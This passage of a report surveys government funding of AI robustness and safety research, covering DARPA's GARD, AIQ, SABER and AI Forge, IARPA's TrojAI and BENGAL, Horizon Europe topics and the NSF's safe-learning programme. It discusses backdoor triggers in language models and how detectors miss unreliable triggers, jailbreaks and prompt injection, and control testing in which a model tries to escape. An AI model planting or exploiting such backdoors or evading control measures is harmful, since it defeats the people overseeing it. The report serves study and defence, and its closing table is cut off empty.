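If two methods make a model equally safe but one reduces its usefulness more, the extra loss comes from that method rather than from safety itself. Much of the safety tax is of this kind, as is some of the damage to neighbouring concepts in image models. There is no obvious reason why making a model safer should weaken its reasoning. Requests for mathematical proofs rarely look like requests for poisons, so a model shouldn't have to get worse at proofs to refuse requests for poisons.

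Other costs would remain with any method, because some harmful users, like the thief who claims to own a shop, send exactly what a harmless user would. Suppose a share $p$ of the people who send a particular question mean harm. Let $H$ be the cost of answering one of them and $C$ the cost of refusing anyone else. A model that sees only the text and must either answer or refuse has an expected cost per request of at least

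$$\min\big(pH,\;(1-p)C\big).$$

Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask about a fatal dose intends harm. If $H$ is 100 times $C$, the expected loss is $0.1C$ from answering and $0.999C$ from refusing, so the model should answer. If $H$ is 10,000 times $C$, the expected loss from answering rises to $10C$, so the model should refuse, even though 999 of every 1,000 refusals will be mistakes. A more intelligent model would face the same choice. The conflict between accuracy and robustness in the artificial X-ray example is similar, because it comes from the data.

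A safe completion can reduce the loss of usefulness by offering an alternative to answering in full or refusing, but only if a partial answer is useful. It would satisfy a patient who is worried about taking two tablets by mistake, but not a nurse who needs the exact figure. Concept erasure has the same limit. A hospital that wants drawings for a leaflet on breast examinations needs some of the images that erasing nudity is meant to prevent, whichever neighbouring concepts are preserved.

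The hospital can reduce errors by giving the chatbot information about who is asking. If nurses have to log in, the chatbot can give them the dose and refuse the same question from the public. The remaining errors then depend on how well the hospital checks who is logging in.

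## Defence agencies and the demand for robustness

An army has to assume that a capable enemy will try to fool its models. A hospital faces less of this threat because it can require nurses to log in and few of its patients want to sabotage its chatbot. Defence and intelligence agencies funded robustness research years before ChatGPT, and the way they run research suits the study of properties that someone can attack.

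### How a defence research programme works

Two US agencies ran the main programmes. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, belongs to the Department of Defense. IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, serves the intelligence agencies. Both pay outside teams to do the research, in roughly these steps:

1. A programme manager chooses a problem and describes it in a call text, the document in which a funder sets out what research it will pay for and how it will judge proposals.
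2. Universities and companies propose solutions, and the agency often pays several of them to work on the same problem. In DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, a call text from 2019, the agency expected to make several awards in one technical area and a single award in the other.
3. A separate team designs the tests. In AI Quantified, a later DARPA programme, some teams develop theory and others evaluate it, according to NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a summary for university researchers.
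4. The research teams submit their results, and the evaluators score them by set measures.

IARPA's TrojAI programme followed this pattern closely. It dealt with trojans, or backdoors, in which somebody tampers with a model so that it behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, which an enemy could alter to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

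*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how the competition worked. Evaluators from NIST and three other institutions planted triggers in some models and left others clean. The research teams wrote detectors, programs that give each model a suspicion score. The evaluators ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen, and NIST posted the results on a public leaderboard. One of the two main measures was the AUC, the kind of score Needham and colleagues used for spotting tests. Here it is the chance that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

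The evaluators could compute this because they had planted the triggers and so knew the right answer for every model. Attacks on a classifier are almost as easy to score, since each one either changes the label or doesn't. Alignment is harder to turn into a competition. Evaluators could plant an unwanted objective in a model and ask teams to find it, but to score whether a model pursues the right objective, they would first have to agree on what it should do in situations nobody has listed.

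### Vehicles, stickers and backdoors

DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, the first programme in this line, in August 2017 with driverless vehicles and drones in mind, as Geospatial World's *DARPA Assured Autonomy seeks to guarantee safety of learning-enabled autonomous systems* reported. The programme did not involve an adversary. Safety standards of the time were written for machines that stop learning once in use. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes an alternative, "continual assurance", in which engineers make a provisional safety case at the design stage and keep checking and revising it while the machine runs.

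The checking has to continue because a proof about a learned model rests on assumptions about unseen data, as Wing pointed out. A monitor can warn when the real data violate those assumptions. One team combined proofs about a vehicle's components with such monitors. The programme's main product was a set of public tools. SRI International, a research institute, received $2.02 million of the funding, according to SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*.

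DARPA launched GARD in February 2019 to defend AI models against deliberate deception. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a self-driving car that read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences worked only against particular known attacks. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quotes a notice in which the agency described researchers as "increasingly pessimistic" about finding better defences. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and tests based on realistic scenarios.

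The public products that DARPA's *GARD* lists are mostly for testing:

- Armory, a platform for repeatable trials of defences
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that already existed and that GARD improved
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in the real world
- a collection from Google of "test dummies", each representing a common approach to defence

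None of these is the theory or the broad defence that DARPA had asked for, though the list may leave out products for military use. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said in March 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. "State of the art" is a modest claim in this field because even the best defences often fail.

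GARD was also fairly small. The Pentagon requested $10 million for it in the 2024 budget and nothing in the 2025 budget, when the programme was ending. For comparison, DefenseScoop reports a 2025 request of $310 million for AI Forward, a broader DARPA initiative to develop "trustworthy technology".

### Perfect scores on an unsolved problem

IARPA first presented TrojAI to researchers in February 2019, started work in 2020 and extended the programme in 2022. The extension covered more kinds of model and added the task of removing trojans to that of finding them.

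Reese and colleagues describe two methods of detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but works best on small models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It takes much more computation, but was arguably the most successful method in the competitions, especially as the models grew.

In the language-model round of April 2024, the best detectors from four teams each had an AUC of 1. The test included only trojaned models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Results varied widely, and the worst were close to chance. Twelve models is a small sample, however, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers had lowered the median detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

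An attacker might well choose an unreliable trigger, because it is less conspicuous and can still be useful. If a trigger works with probability $q$ and the attacker can try it $n$ times, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q=0.2$ and ten attempts, this is 89%. The entry requirement therefore kept a realistic kind of attack out of the official test.

The detectors also tended to overfit to each round. Many still worked when the model's architecture changed but were very sensitive to training details such as the learning rate. Removing a trojan without damaging the model remains unsolved, and Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because the models accept too many possible inputs to search. The programme didn't cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, AI agents or advanced reasoning models. Four perfect scores don't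 contradict these findings, because they only measured how well the detectors found the triggers that the evaluators had chosen to plant.

In TrojAI, detectors kept raising false alarms about clean models, some of which had learned shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, but it can also cause mistakes when nobody is attacking, for instance when a photo shows a cow on a beach. The evaluators weren't looking for this finding, but it may be TrojAI's most useful one for ordinary developers. At least in this case, research on adversaries also revealed a cause of errors under distribution shift.

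### From classifiers to language models

In August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, IARPA invited researchers to a briefing on BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations). IARPA's *BENGAL Proposers' Day* (2023) describes broader aims than TrojAI's. Intelligence analysts wanted language models that could summarise information without unwarranted bias, toxic language or errors, and preserve attribution to original sources. IARPA also wanted to identify and limit adversaries' hazardous uses of language models.

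In slides from October 2023, IARPA (2023) described the whole problem in terms of "threat modes" and vulnerabilities, even though a model can produce a biased summary without an attacker. IARPA set the realistic goal of letting analysts "work resiliently with imperfect models". This goal favours research on detecting and managing a model's faults over research on giving it better aims.

The agency has since changed its description. In December 2023, IARPA's *BENGAL* (2023) listed "LLM biases, threats and vulnerabilities" as what the programme would study. The corresponding sentence on the current page, IARPA's *BENGAL*, omits "biases". This needn't mean the research has changed, since bias is still in the programme's name. IARPA's director, Rick Muller, also mentioned bias before anything else when he announced that the agency had chosen its teams, as MeriTalk reported.

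DARPA's AI Quantified (AIQ), which opened for proposals in June 2024, is closer to the mathematics of certification. DARPA's *AIQ* criticises the practice of testing AI systems with quizzes designed for people, because a model might answer differently after a simple rewording. The medical studies by Alkaeed and colleagues have since confirmed that rewording often changes a model's answers. The programme's hypothesis is that mathematical methods and better measurement can guarantee what a model can do and when. It applies to three levels of capability, from specific problems up to broad classes of problem, according to EPFL's *U.S. DOD DARPA*, a summary of the call.

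The guarantees DARPA seeks through its Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme are ambitious, given how little existing guarantees cover even for image classifiers. DARPA acknowledged in its call that methods for such guarantees "do not currently exist". SRI International won a contract in May 2025 (SAM Daily, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, 2025). That December, the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to lead the programme's testing (Kitware, *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, 2025).

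A $1.8 million DARPA award to the University of Maryland and New York University probably belongs to AIQ too. University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* doesn't name the programme, and neither does the version of the story from TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI to which two of the researchers belong. Soheil Feizi, Furong Huang and Andrew Wilson plan to work on three problems:

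- keeping a language model's answers stable when someone rephrases the question, partly through smoothing
- finding out what lets a model handle tasks it wasn't trained on
- defending it against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the material a model reads

The first two match AIQ's concerns about rewording and generalisation almost exactly. Feizi describes the goal as a "certifiable safety net". Work on jailbreaks would also have fitted GARD, but GARD was already winding down in 2024.

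### Testing in the field

DARPA's next programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), moves the tests out of the laboratory. The agency published the call in March 2025. The programme covers self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years, not generative models specifically. It aims to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. Some contractors design exercises with unmanned vehicles, while others supply the attacks and make up the red team, according to the questions and answers in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). DARPA made at least two awards on 1 February 2026, one worth $4,699,075, as GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026)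 records.

The programme responds to a gap in the earlier work. DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Six years after GARD began with an altered stop sign, DARPA still didn't know how much such attacks would matter in a war. A sticker that fools a classifier in a laboratory may fail in dust or at a distance. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, wants to find out whether a combination of weaker attacks could do more damage than any one of them.

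DARPA's AI Forge, the newest of these programmes, comes closer to alignment. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Interpretability means understanding a model's internal workings, and control usually means keeping a model within limits even if it doesn't share its operators' aims. The plan put DARPA in charge, with help from the National Science Foundation and from CAISI, a centre for AI standards in the Department of Commerce. The research challenges in DARPA (2026), published in June, draw on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from the US military. In a request for information from American universities, DARPA wrote that it expected to make several awards each year.

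Unlike a trojan detector, a control system has to work when the threat comes from the model itself. Evaluators can still test it adversarially by having a model try to escape. A defence agency's methods therefore suit control much better than they suit the question of what goals a model should have.

### Two Australian grants

Australia's Department of Defence has funded similar work on a smaller scale at Monash University in Melbourne, through a project called Trustworthy Machine Learning. In 2024 Tuan-Anh Bui, who led Monash's research on concept erasure, announced on a personal website that the department was extending this into a new three-year project on generative models (tuananhbui89, 2024). Bui described the new project as covering "alignment, safety, and robustness" and called it the first major grant on generative AI in Monash's Faculty of Information Technology.

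A later post, tuananhbui89 (2025), gives what seems to be the same project a title, Trustworthy Generative AI: Towards Safe and Aligned Foundation Models, and a budget of A$800,000. Professor Dinh Phung leads it. It has four streams:

- certification
- alignment
- multimodality, which concerns models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images
- personalisation, which Bui leads

These streams don't correspond exactly to the three properties in the first announcement. Certification is one way to establish robustness, and alignment has its own stream. Multimodality and personalisation describe what a model can do, and each can make the other properties harder to achieve. A model that accepts pictures gives attackers another input to exploit. Fine-tuning a model for each user may undo some of its safety training, as fine-tuning did with Llama 2 in experiments by Qi and colleagues.

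The budget of A$800,000 is modest for such a wide subject. Divided equally among the streams over three years, it gives each about A$67,000 a year, less than the cost of one full-time researcher. A project of this size can add to a group's existing work but can hardly build a new field. The group's papers on concept erasure appeared in 2024 and 2025, the years of the two announcements, but neither announcement links any publication to the grant, so it would be premature to credit the department with those results.

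In January 2026 the University of New South Wales (UNSW) won A$3,220,633, about four times as much, from a programme of the Australian Defence Force's Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator. Templeton reports in *UNSW Sydney lands $3m Defence project to build next-gen AI* that Professor Flora Salim's team will build multimodal foundation models for places where data are unpredictable and connections unreliable. The models' defences include filters on inputs and outputs, and robust training against attacks. The university calls the intended result "trustworthy, resilient AI", a phrase that here refers to performance, security and reasoning across kinds of data. Alignment isn't among the project's stated aims.

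The funder also expects different things from the two grants. Monash is studying the properties of generative models in general, while UNSW is building a system that the director of its AI institute hopes to see in "critical ADF infrastructure". That system is supposed to keep learning and updating itself in the field. This raises the same problem that motivated Assured Autonomy, because a test before deployment provides little evidence about a model that has since changed. The UNSW team would need to repeat its security tests as the model learns, possibly in places with no connection to a laboratory.

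### Aligned with whose intentions?

DARPA's public descriptions of Assured Autonomy, GARD, AIQ and SABER don't mention alignment. The Maryland announcement mentions it only in discussing attacks. The researchers want to use reinforcement learning to help models "stay aligned with their intended goals" when somebody tries to manipulate them. In this report's terms, that is robustness, because the researchers take the goals as given.

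Safety also means something different for a military. In its AIQ call, DARPA asks for "safe and responsible operation" that minimises the probability and consequences of failure, and it describes the programme as part of a plan to improve American forces' ability to fight. A weapon that misses its target has failed in this sense, even though fewer people may get hurt. A military can't define safety as the avoidance of all harm, though it can still care a great deal about harm to civilians and its own troops.

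An operator, a commander and the law may also require conflicting things of a military system. In its 2025 budget request, DARPA asked for more money for highly autonomous AI that follows the Defense Department's ethics principles, according to Defense One's *The big AI research DARPA is funding this year* (2024). Such a system would put the department's rules above an operator's wishes. The same request included a programme to let ordinary commercial drones make decisions without a remote pilot, which would give people fewer chances to notice a bad decision.

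If an operator orders a drone to attack an ambulance, a drone aligned with the operator will attack, while one aligned with the laws of war will refuse. But an enemy who knows that the second drone spares ambulances can paint a red cross on a tank, so that drone also has to be hard to deceive. In this case, a military has good reason to want alignment and robustness together.

Robustness alone would not be enough here, just as it was not enough for the chatbot that reassured everyone with chest pain. If developers taught a system that any man with a rifle is a soldier, it could withstand every red-team attack and pass a trojan detector, yet still misclassify a farmer with a rifle every time.

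## Civil science funders and their calls

Defence agencies fund robustness research because they expect enemies to attack their models. Civil science funders worry more often about accidents, such as a self-driving car crashing on an unfamiliar road, and about whether domestic companies will be able to sell such cars. They fund some of the same research as defence agencies, but they ask for quite different things in their calls.

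One example is Horizon Europe, the EU's research and innovation programme for 2021 to 2027. It offers funding through calls, which are divided into topics, each with its own text and budget. The topic on explainable and robust AI is especially useful here because the European Commission wrote it twice.

### A topic rewritten for generative models

Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants, describes the original plan on its page *Explainable and Robust AI*. The Commission meant to open the topic on 15 November 2023 with a budget of €30 million. About four weeks beforehand, it announced that it intended to cancel the topic, because it was considering new ones to suit "the policy needs emerging from the fast evolving trend" in AI. It was still discussing the new topics, but said that generative AI and foundation models could be an important part of them. The Commission cancelled the original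 topic on the day it was due to open.

A replacement with the same title opened in April 2024. Its official text is on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, and much of it is identical to the original.

| | Planned for 2023 | Opened in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | €30 million | €15 million |
| What projects should improve | AI systems | AI systems, "including generative AI models" |
| Why it is urgent | No particular reason | The rapid growth of generative AI, which nobody can yet explain and which sometimes invents facts |
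| Suggested methods | Transformers, reinforcement learning, combinations of learning and reasoning, and others | The same, plus fine-tuning of foundation models, self-supervised learning and neurosymbolic methods |
| Accuracy | An "acceptable loss" | An "acceptable loss" |

Neurosymbolic methods combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic. Apart from such additions, the Commission kept its existing research problem and applied it to a new kind of model. In both versions, it wanted AI that performs safely in ordinary conditions and can detect when those conditions no longer hold.

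The phrase "acceptable loss" of accuracy and efficiency is unusually frank for a call text. The funder concedes that robustness may involve a trade-off, as Tsipras and colleagues had argued in 2018, but doesn't specify how much loss is acceptable. A six-point loss of accuracy might be fine for a warehouse robot but terrible for a machine that reads X-rays, so applicants had to judge this for themselves.

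The Commission also wrote that trustworthy AI should be "aligned with rights and obligations around the use of AI systems in Europe", which means alignment with the law. A hospital chatbot could respect every patient's privacy and treat all groups equally but still give dangerous advice, such as telling patients not to worry about chest pain.

Applicants had to work towards only one of two outcomes: better robustness, performance and reliability, or better explainability, accountability, transparency and autonomy. The Commission expected projects to begin at level 2 or 3 on the EU's nine-level scale of technological readiness and to finish at level 4 or 5. Roughly, this means starting with an idea or a first demonstration and ending with something that works in a laboratory or a realistic setting. A purely mathematical project would have had trouble meeting that condition.

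The testing also differs from DARPA's and IARPA's. In TrojAI, an independent team planted the trojans and scored every detector the same way, while Horizon Europe projects choose many of their own measures of progress. The Commission did expect the winners to join a shared challenge on explainability and robustness, but this is much looser than testing by evaluators who already know the correct answers.

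### 131 proposals, three grants

The Commission received 131 proposals on the new topic, according to the results on Ideal-ist. Its evaluators scored 92 of them above the quality threshold. Those 92 requested €673 million in total, about 45 times the budget, and the Commission funded three of them.

The cut-off for funding was 15 points, the maximum. Fourteen proposals scored at least 14, but 11 of them were not funded. One proposal was put on a reserve list. It is hard to believe that evaluators can reliably distinguish between proposals with such close scores, and luck probably played some part in the choice.

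The Commission had planned two grants of €7.5 million each. Three of that size would have cost €22.5 million, so it must have either added money or made the grants smaller.

Another topic in the same call covered giving large AI models new abilities and new kinds of data. It attracted 27 proposals, of which two won. The 19 that passed the threshold asked for an average of €23 million each. If the winners asked for about the average, together they cost €47 million, roughly three times the budget for explainable and robust AI. So the EU appears to have spent much more on giving models new abilities than on making them robust, although nearly five times as many teams applied to work on robustness.

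TU Wien Informatics' *RobustifAI Launch!* (2025) names RobustifAI as one of the three winners. Another may have been AIXPERT, which CORDIS's *Building trustworthy, explainable and accountable AI across models* lists under the same call. AIXPERT's aims follow the explainability outcome almost word for word, and it has a partner in Toronto, which fits the Commission's wish for cooperation with Canada and India. The project is building a platform of AI agents that can surround models of any design and explain what those models do, with trials planned in healthcare, recruitment, manufacturing, educational robotics and the creative industries. If AIXPERT did win under this topic, the Commission funded robustness and explainability, the two halves of the topic's title, through separate projects.

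### Three kinds of robustness

RobustifAI runs from June 2025 to May 2028 with a budget of €9.3 million. Xiaowei Huang at the University of Liverpool leads it, according to Masaryk University's *Robustifying Generative AI through Human-Centric Integration of Neural and Symbolic Methods*. It launched with 18 partners, including seven universities, Siemens and the defence and electronics company Thales. Divided equally, the budget would give each partner about €170,000 a year. CORDIS now lists the Indian partner, in Kanpur, as no longer participating.

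The project deals with human cyber-physical systems, in which computers, people and machines act together in the physical world. One example would be a hospital robot that uses a generative model to plan how it delivers medicines. According to the project's CORDIS entry, generative AI models lack technical, operational and user robustness. The entry doesn't define these terms, but they match fairly well the changes in inputs, surroundings and users that this report uses to define robustness.

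- Technical robustness presumably concerns the model itself. The robot should still recognise a wheelchair when its camera image is slightly blurred.
- Operational robustness concerns the surroundings. The robot should cope when builders close a corridor, or at least notice that its map is out of date.
- User robustness concerns the people. The robot should respond properly to a surgeon giving clipped orders and to a confused patient who speaks little English.

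A robot could easily have one of these without the others. Testing it on thousands of distorted images wouldn't reveal that it misunderstands patients with strong accents.

To achieve all three, RobustifAI has three lines of work:

1. Finding out what people need from a system, expressing it, and embedding it in the neural model.
2. Combining neural models with symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic that people can check.
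3. Helping systems adapt to changes in their environment and to differences between users.

The work on people's needs is very close to alignment, although the project's description never uses the word. A developer who has to find out what patients want from a robot, write it down and train the robot to follow it faces the usual alignment problem, including the chance that patients want different things. RobustifAI therefore treats part of alignment as robustness work, unlike Ji and colleagues, who classed robustness as a component of alignment.

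Helping systems adapt also means engineers have to retest a robot whenever it changes its behaviour to suit a ward, a problem DARPA faced in Assured Autonomy.

According to TU Wien Informatics, the partners work on physical systems because these act in real time, interact with people and can hurt them immediately. The partners therefore regard them as the most demanding case and hope that the solutions will carry over to other fields. That hope is reasonable for some methods. But while robots are demanding because their failures are dangerous, they may be less demanding than chatbots when it comes to defining a failure, since "don't hit the patient" is a much clearer rule than "don't give misleading advice".

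### Shields for robots

One early result illustrates this difference. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studies shields, which are programs that block dangerous actions. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, so it may try something dangerous. At every step, the shield lists the actions that are safe enough, and the agent picks one.

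Engineers need two things to build a shield. They need a model of the world, which lists the possible states and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a precise rule about what must never happen, such as a collision. They can then compute the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$, looking $h$ steps ahead:

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\cdot\text{risk}(s',\,h-1)$$

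$P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The risk of $s'$ is the chance of breaking the rule from there if the agent always takes the safest available action.

Suppose the hospital robot is approaching a patient. If it keeps its speed, it has a 90% chance of reaching a state with a risk of 0.02 and a 10% chance of reaching one with a risk of 0.5, so the risk is $0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.5$, or 0.068. If braking has a risk of 0.001 and the engineers have set a limit of 0.05, the shield allows braking and blocks the robot from keeping its speed.

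Rieder and colleagues sort states by these risks. In a safe state, every action's risk is below the limit, and in a critical state, only some actions meet that condition. In a dangerous state, every action's risk is above the limit, so the shield permits only the least risky action. In an unsafe state, the agent has already broken the rule.

A shield of this kind can give strong guarantees but is hard to understand, because it is usually an enormous table with an entry for every state. An engineer can't easily tell from it why the robot braked. The team therefore explains the shield with small decision trees, in three steps. In their example, an agent at position 3 wants to keep its speed while an object stands at position 7.

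1. A tree built in advance shows that the state is critical, because the object is between 3 and 10 metres away.
2. A tree built on the spot shows that only braking is safe, because the distance is less than 5 metres.
3. If the user wants more detail about the blocked action, a tree of consequences shows that keeping speed would bring the agent to position 5, from which even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

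In the experiments, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shields. This should make them easier to read, but it doesn't measure how well a nurse would understand one.

The method isn't specific to generative models, but in principle it could supervise a robot that takes its plans from a foundation model, since the shield works outside the agent and needs to know only which actions are available. It would be much harder to use on a chatbot, because nobody can list every state of a conversation, give the probability that a sentence will lead a patient to do something dangerous, and define "dangerous" precisely enough for a program to check. Text lacks an obvious perturbation set for the same reason.

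Masaryk University lists two other publications from the project. One is on monitoring a network's hidden layers to find the parts of an image that differ from its training data. This fits the Commission's request for systems that recognise their limits. The other is on how laypeople understand attack-defence trees, a kind of diagram used in security. None of the three titles mentions generative AI. This is only one partner's list, and the project isn't yet halfway through, but so far the university's output looks more like a continuation of its work on formal methods than a new line of research.

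That may be partly what the Commission paid for. It had added neurosymbolic methods to the call text in 2024, and RobustifAI's full name includes "Neural and Symbolic Methods". But several partners were already experts in such methods. TU Wien and the Austrian Institute of Technology had worked together on the safety of autonomous systems for a decade, and the Hebrew University describes Guy Katz's expertise in verification as central to the project's goal. The companies have their own reasons to join. *New Horizon Europe project RobustifAI* (2025), a post about the launch, calls generative AI one of the key strategic innovations at Siemens.

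### "Alignment with human values"

In 2025 the European Commission's interest in generative AI grew much larger and more commercial. The Commission planned to spend close to €700 million on GenAI4EU, an initiative to promote generative AI in European industries from energy to farming. It noted that only 13.5% of EU companies had adopted AI.

The CORDIS topic *Robust and trustworthy GenerativeAI for Robotics and industrial automation* begins with productivity, and every applicant had to show how the project would make its sector more competitive. Each project could spend up to €30 million developing a foundation model, as much as the Commission had once planned for the whole topic on explainable and robust AI. Each project also had to spend at least €10 million more adapting the model for particular companies. The Commission still required safety and cybersecurity, but it wanted them so that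 factories could use the robots.

Alignment appears in a different topic, *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, which is listed on CORDIS and was open from June to October 2025. In it, the Commission asks for better ways to evaluate general-purpose models for their "trustworthy and ethical behaviour", to ensure "their reliability, fairness, and alignment with human values". A year earlier, it had wanted AI aligned with rights and obligations. Human values are a far broader target, and closer to what alignment researchers usually mean by alignment.

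The research the Commission offered to pay for is narrower. Proposals had to cover at least one of these areas:

- predicting which new abilities models will develop, whether useful or harmful
- assessing abilities that have large economic effects or could be misused, for example in cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- explaining the mechanisms inside a model that give rise to new abilities

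All three are about what models can do, which can be quite different from what they tend to do, the subject of alignment. For example, a test might show that a model knows how to poison someone, but not whether it would help a relative keep an old man drowsy until he signed a will. A team could therefore have met the terms of the topic without measuring alignment.

The Commission required a real contribution from the social sciences and humanities. This is sensible because the topic mentions human values, and computer scientists have no special expertise in what those are. But none of the research areas was about values, which makes the requirement harder to take seriously.

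Projects were also expected to share their results openly unless they had a legitimate reason not to. Sharing is normally good scientific practice, but the call's exception may matter more than the rule because public tests can leak into training data. Teams that design tests of dangerous abilities have a second reason for secrecy, since a good set of questions about weapons may be informative in itself.

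The EU's other projects on trustworthy AI vary widely. *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026), from HaDEA, the agency that manages many of these grants, introduces six. TRUMAN works on attacks against privacy, fairness and security, and FAITH is developing a way to assess trustworthiness, to be tested in seven fields, from robotics to education. HumAIne concerns collaboration between people and AI. EXTRA-BRAIN is building networks that imitate the brain and learn from a few examples, while TURING develops generative models of physical processes such as turbulence and weather. The last two would be worthwhile almost regardless of whether they were labelled trustworthy AI. The six were to meet at a workshop called "Robust and trustworthy AI is not one-size-fits-all". That title is accurate, but "trustworthy" gives applicants little guidance on what to study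 when it covers both defending against hackers and modelling the weather.

### Evidence for the safety of a whole system

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) was much more specific. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), its call for a programme on systems with machine-learning components, sets out at length what would and would not count as safety research.

Safety in this programme includes robustness, resilience to rare events and reliability when people make mistakes. The NSF's examples of undesirable behaviour include crashes, overconfidence and "competently achieving unintended objectives". The last is almost exactly the failure Mikulik considered most dangerous, so the programme did include alignment, though it described it in other terms.

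The NSF also ruled out four kinds of proposal. Applicants couldn't apply existing machine-learning methods without considering safety characteristics such as robustness, or study learning-enabled systems without also studying their safety. They couldn't propose to make a system safer mainly by making it more accurate, a practice that Ren and colleagues criticised as safetywashing the following year. They also couldn't propose research on securing systems against adversaries.

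The last exclusion rules out work on deliberate deception, which was the whole subject of DARPA's GARD programme. This division of labour makes sense and keeps a civil programme from duplicating a military one. But it is awkward for generative models, because jailbreaks are a problem of safety and alignment as well as of security. A team studying why safety training fails could have used this money to study rare or unusual questions, but presumably not questions asked deliberately to make the training fail.

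The central demand was for end-to-end safety, meaning the safety of the complete system rather than of its parts. Imagine that a hospital's X-ray classifier misses 1% of pneumonia cases, and that a second program, which checks the images, fails to catch 10% of the cases it should. If the two fail independently, the hospital misses only 0.1% of cases. But both programs may have trouble with the same blurry images. In general, when $A$ is a miss by the classifier and $B$ a miss by the checker,

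$$P(A\cap B)\le\min\big(P(A),P(B)\big),$$

so the hospital could miss as many as 1% of cases, and the checker would then be useless. Separate tests of the two programs can't tell these situations apart. Somebody has to test them together.

Each team had to explain in plain English what safety would mean for its system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and provide techniques for measuring how safe the system was. It then had to validate them with simulations, prototypes and, as far as possible, real systems. For its larger grants, the NSF rejected without review any proposal that lacked an experiment on a real system. The evidence could be mathematical or empirical, but had to be rigorous.

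Rigorous empirical evidence about rare failures requires many tests. If a system fails with probability $p$, the chance that it passes all $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a team needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the tests. The NSF recognised this and asked for test data from realistic but "appropriately pessimistic" environments.

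### Eleven projects, mostly about machines that move

The NSF planned to spend $20 million on the programme over two years. The philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners in it. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. The NSF barred employees of both organisations from taking part in any proposal.

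The first round went slightly over plan, with $10.9 million for 11 projects, or about $1 million each. National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* describes them. Most deal with the sort of system that the defence agencies and RobustifAI also study:

- Princeton planned a supervisor that watches self-driving cars and home robots and intervenes when necessary, much like a shield.
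- Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked on power systems that meet conditions unlike their training data.
- The University of Virginia planned to search for rare but realistic traffic situations that make autonomous vehicles fail, then improve the software so that the failures don't recur.
- Wisconsin planned algorithms that detect unfamiliar data.

The Virginia project's scenarios are called "adversarial", although no adversary is involved. The software searches for accidents as an enemy would, but these accidents could happen by chance. This method is useful for a civil funder, and it also shows that attacks and accidents are harder to separate in a laboratory than in a call text.

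Only two of the summaries are clearly about generative AI. Harvard researchers proposed mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT "will not stray from their intended behavior", with checks and fail-safes that can be sustained. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to verify and enforce safety constraints on programs that generate sequences, as language models do when they write text. Their work is meant to reduce unexpected failures, prevent discrimination, and align AI with human values and social norms.

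These are also the two projects whose summaries come closest to alignment, which is probably no coincidence. A power company can describe a safe power grid fairly completely in terms of voltages and blackouts, and the difficult part is keeping the system within those limits. With a chatbot, researchers also have to work out what the limits should be. A funder that extends a robustness programme to generative models will therefore tend to pay for some alignment research, even if it didn't intend to.

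Two projects out of 11 is a small share for a programme that started three months after the release of ChatGPT. The timing may explain it, since the first proposals were due by May 2023 and most applicants would have built on research they were already doing. The demand for rigorous evidence probably also favoured robots and vehicles, whose designers had decades of experience writing safety specifications. The programme accepted proposals once more, in January 2024, and the NSF now marks the call text as archived.

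The sums in the table are in each funder's own currency and don't all measure the same thing. A topic's budget is the amount the EU sets aside for all winning projects combined, while a project's total can include costs the EU doesn't cover.

| Funder and programme | Properties named | Sum | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
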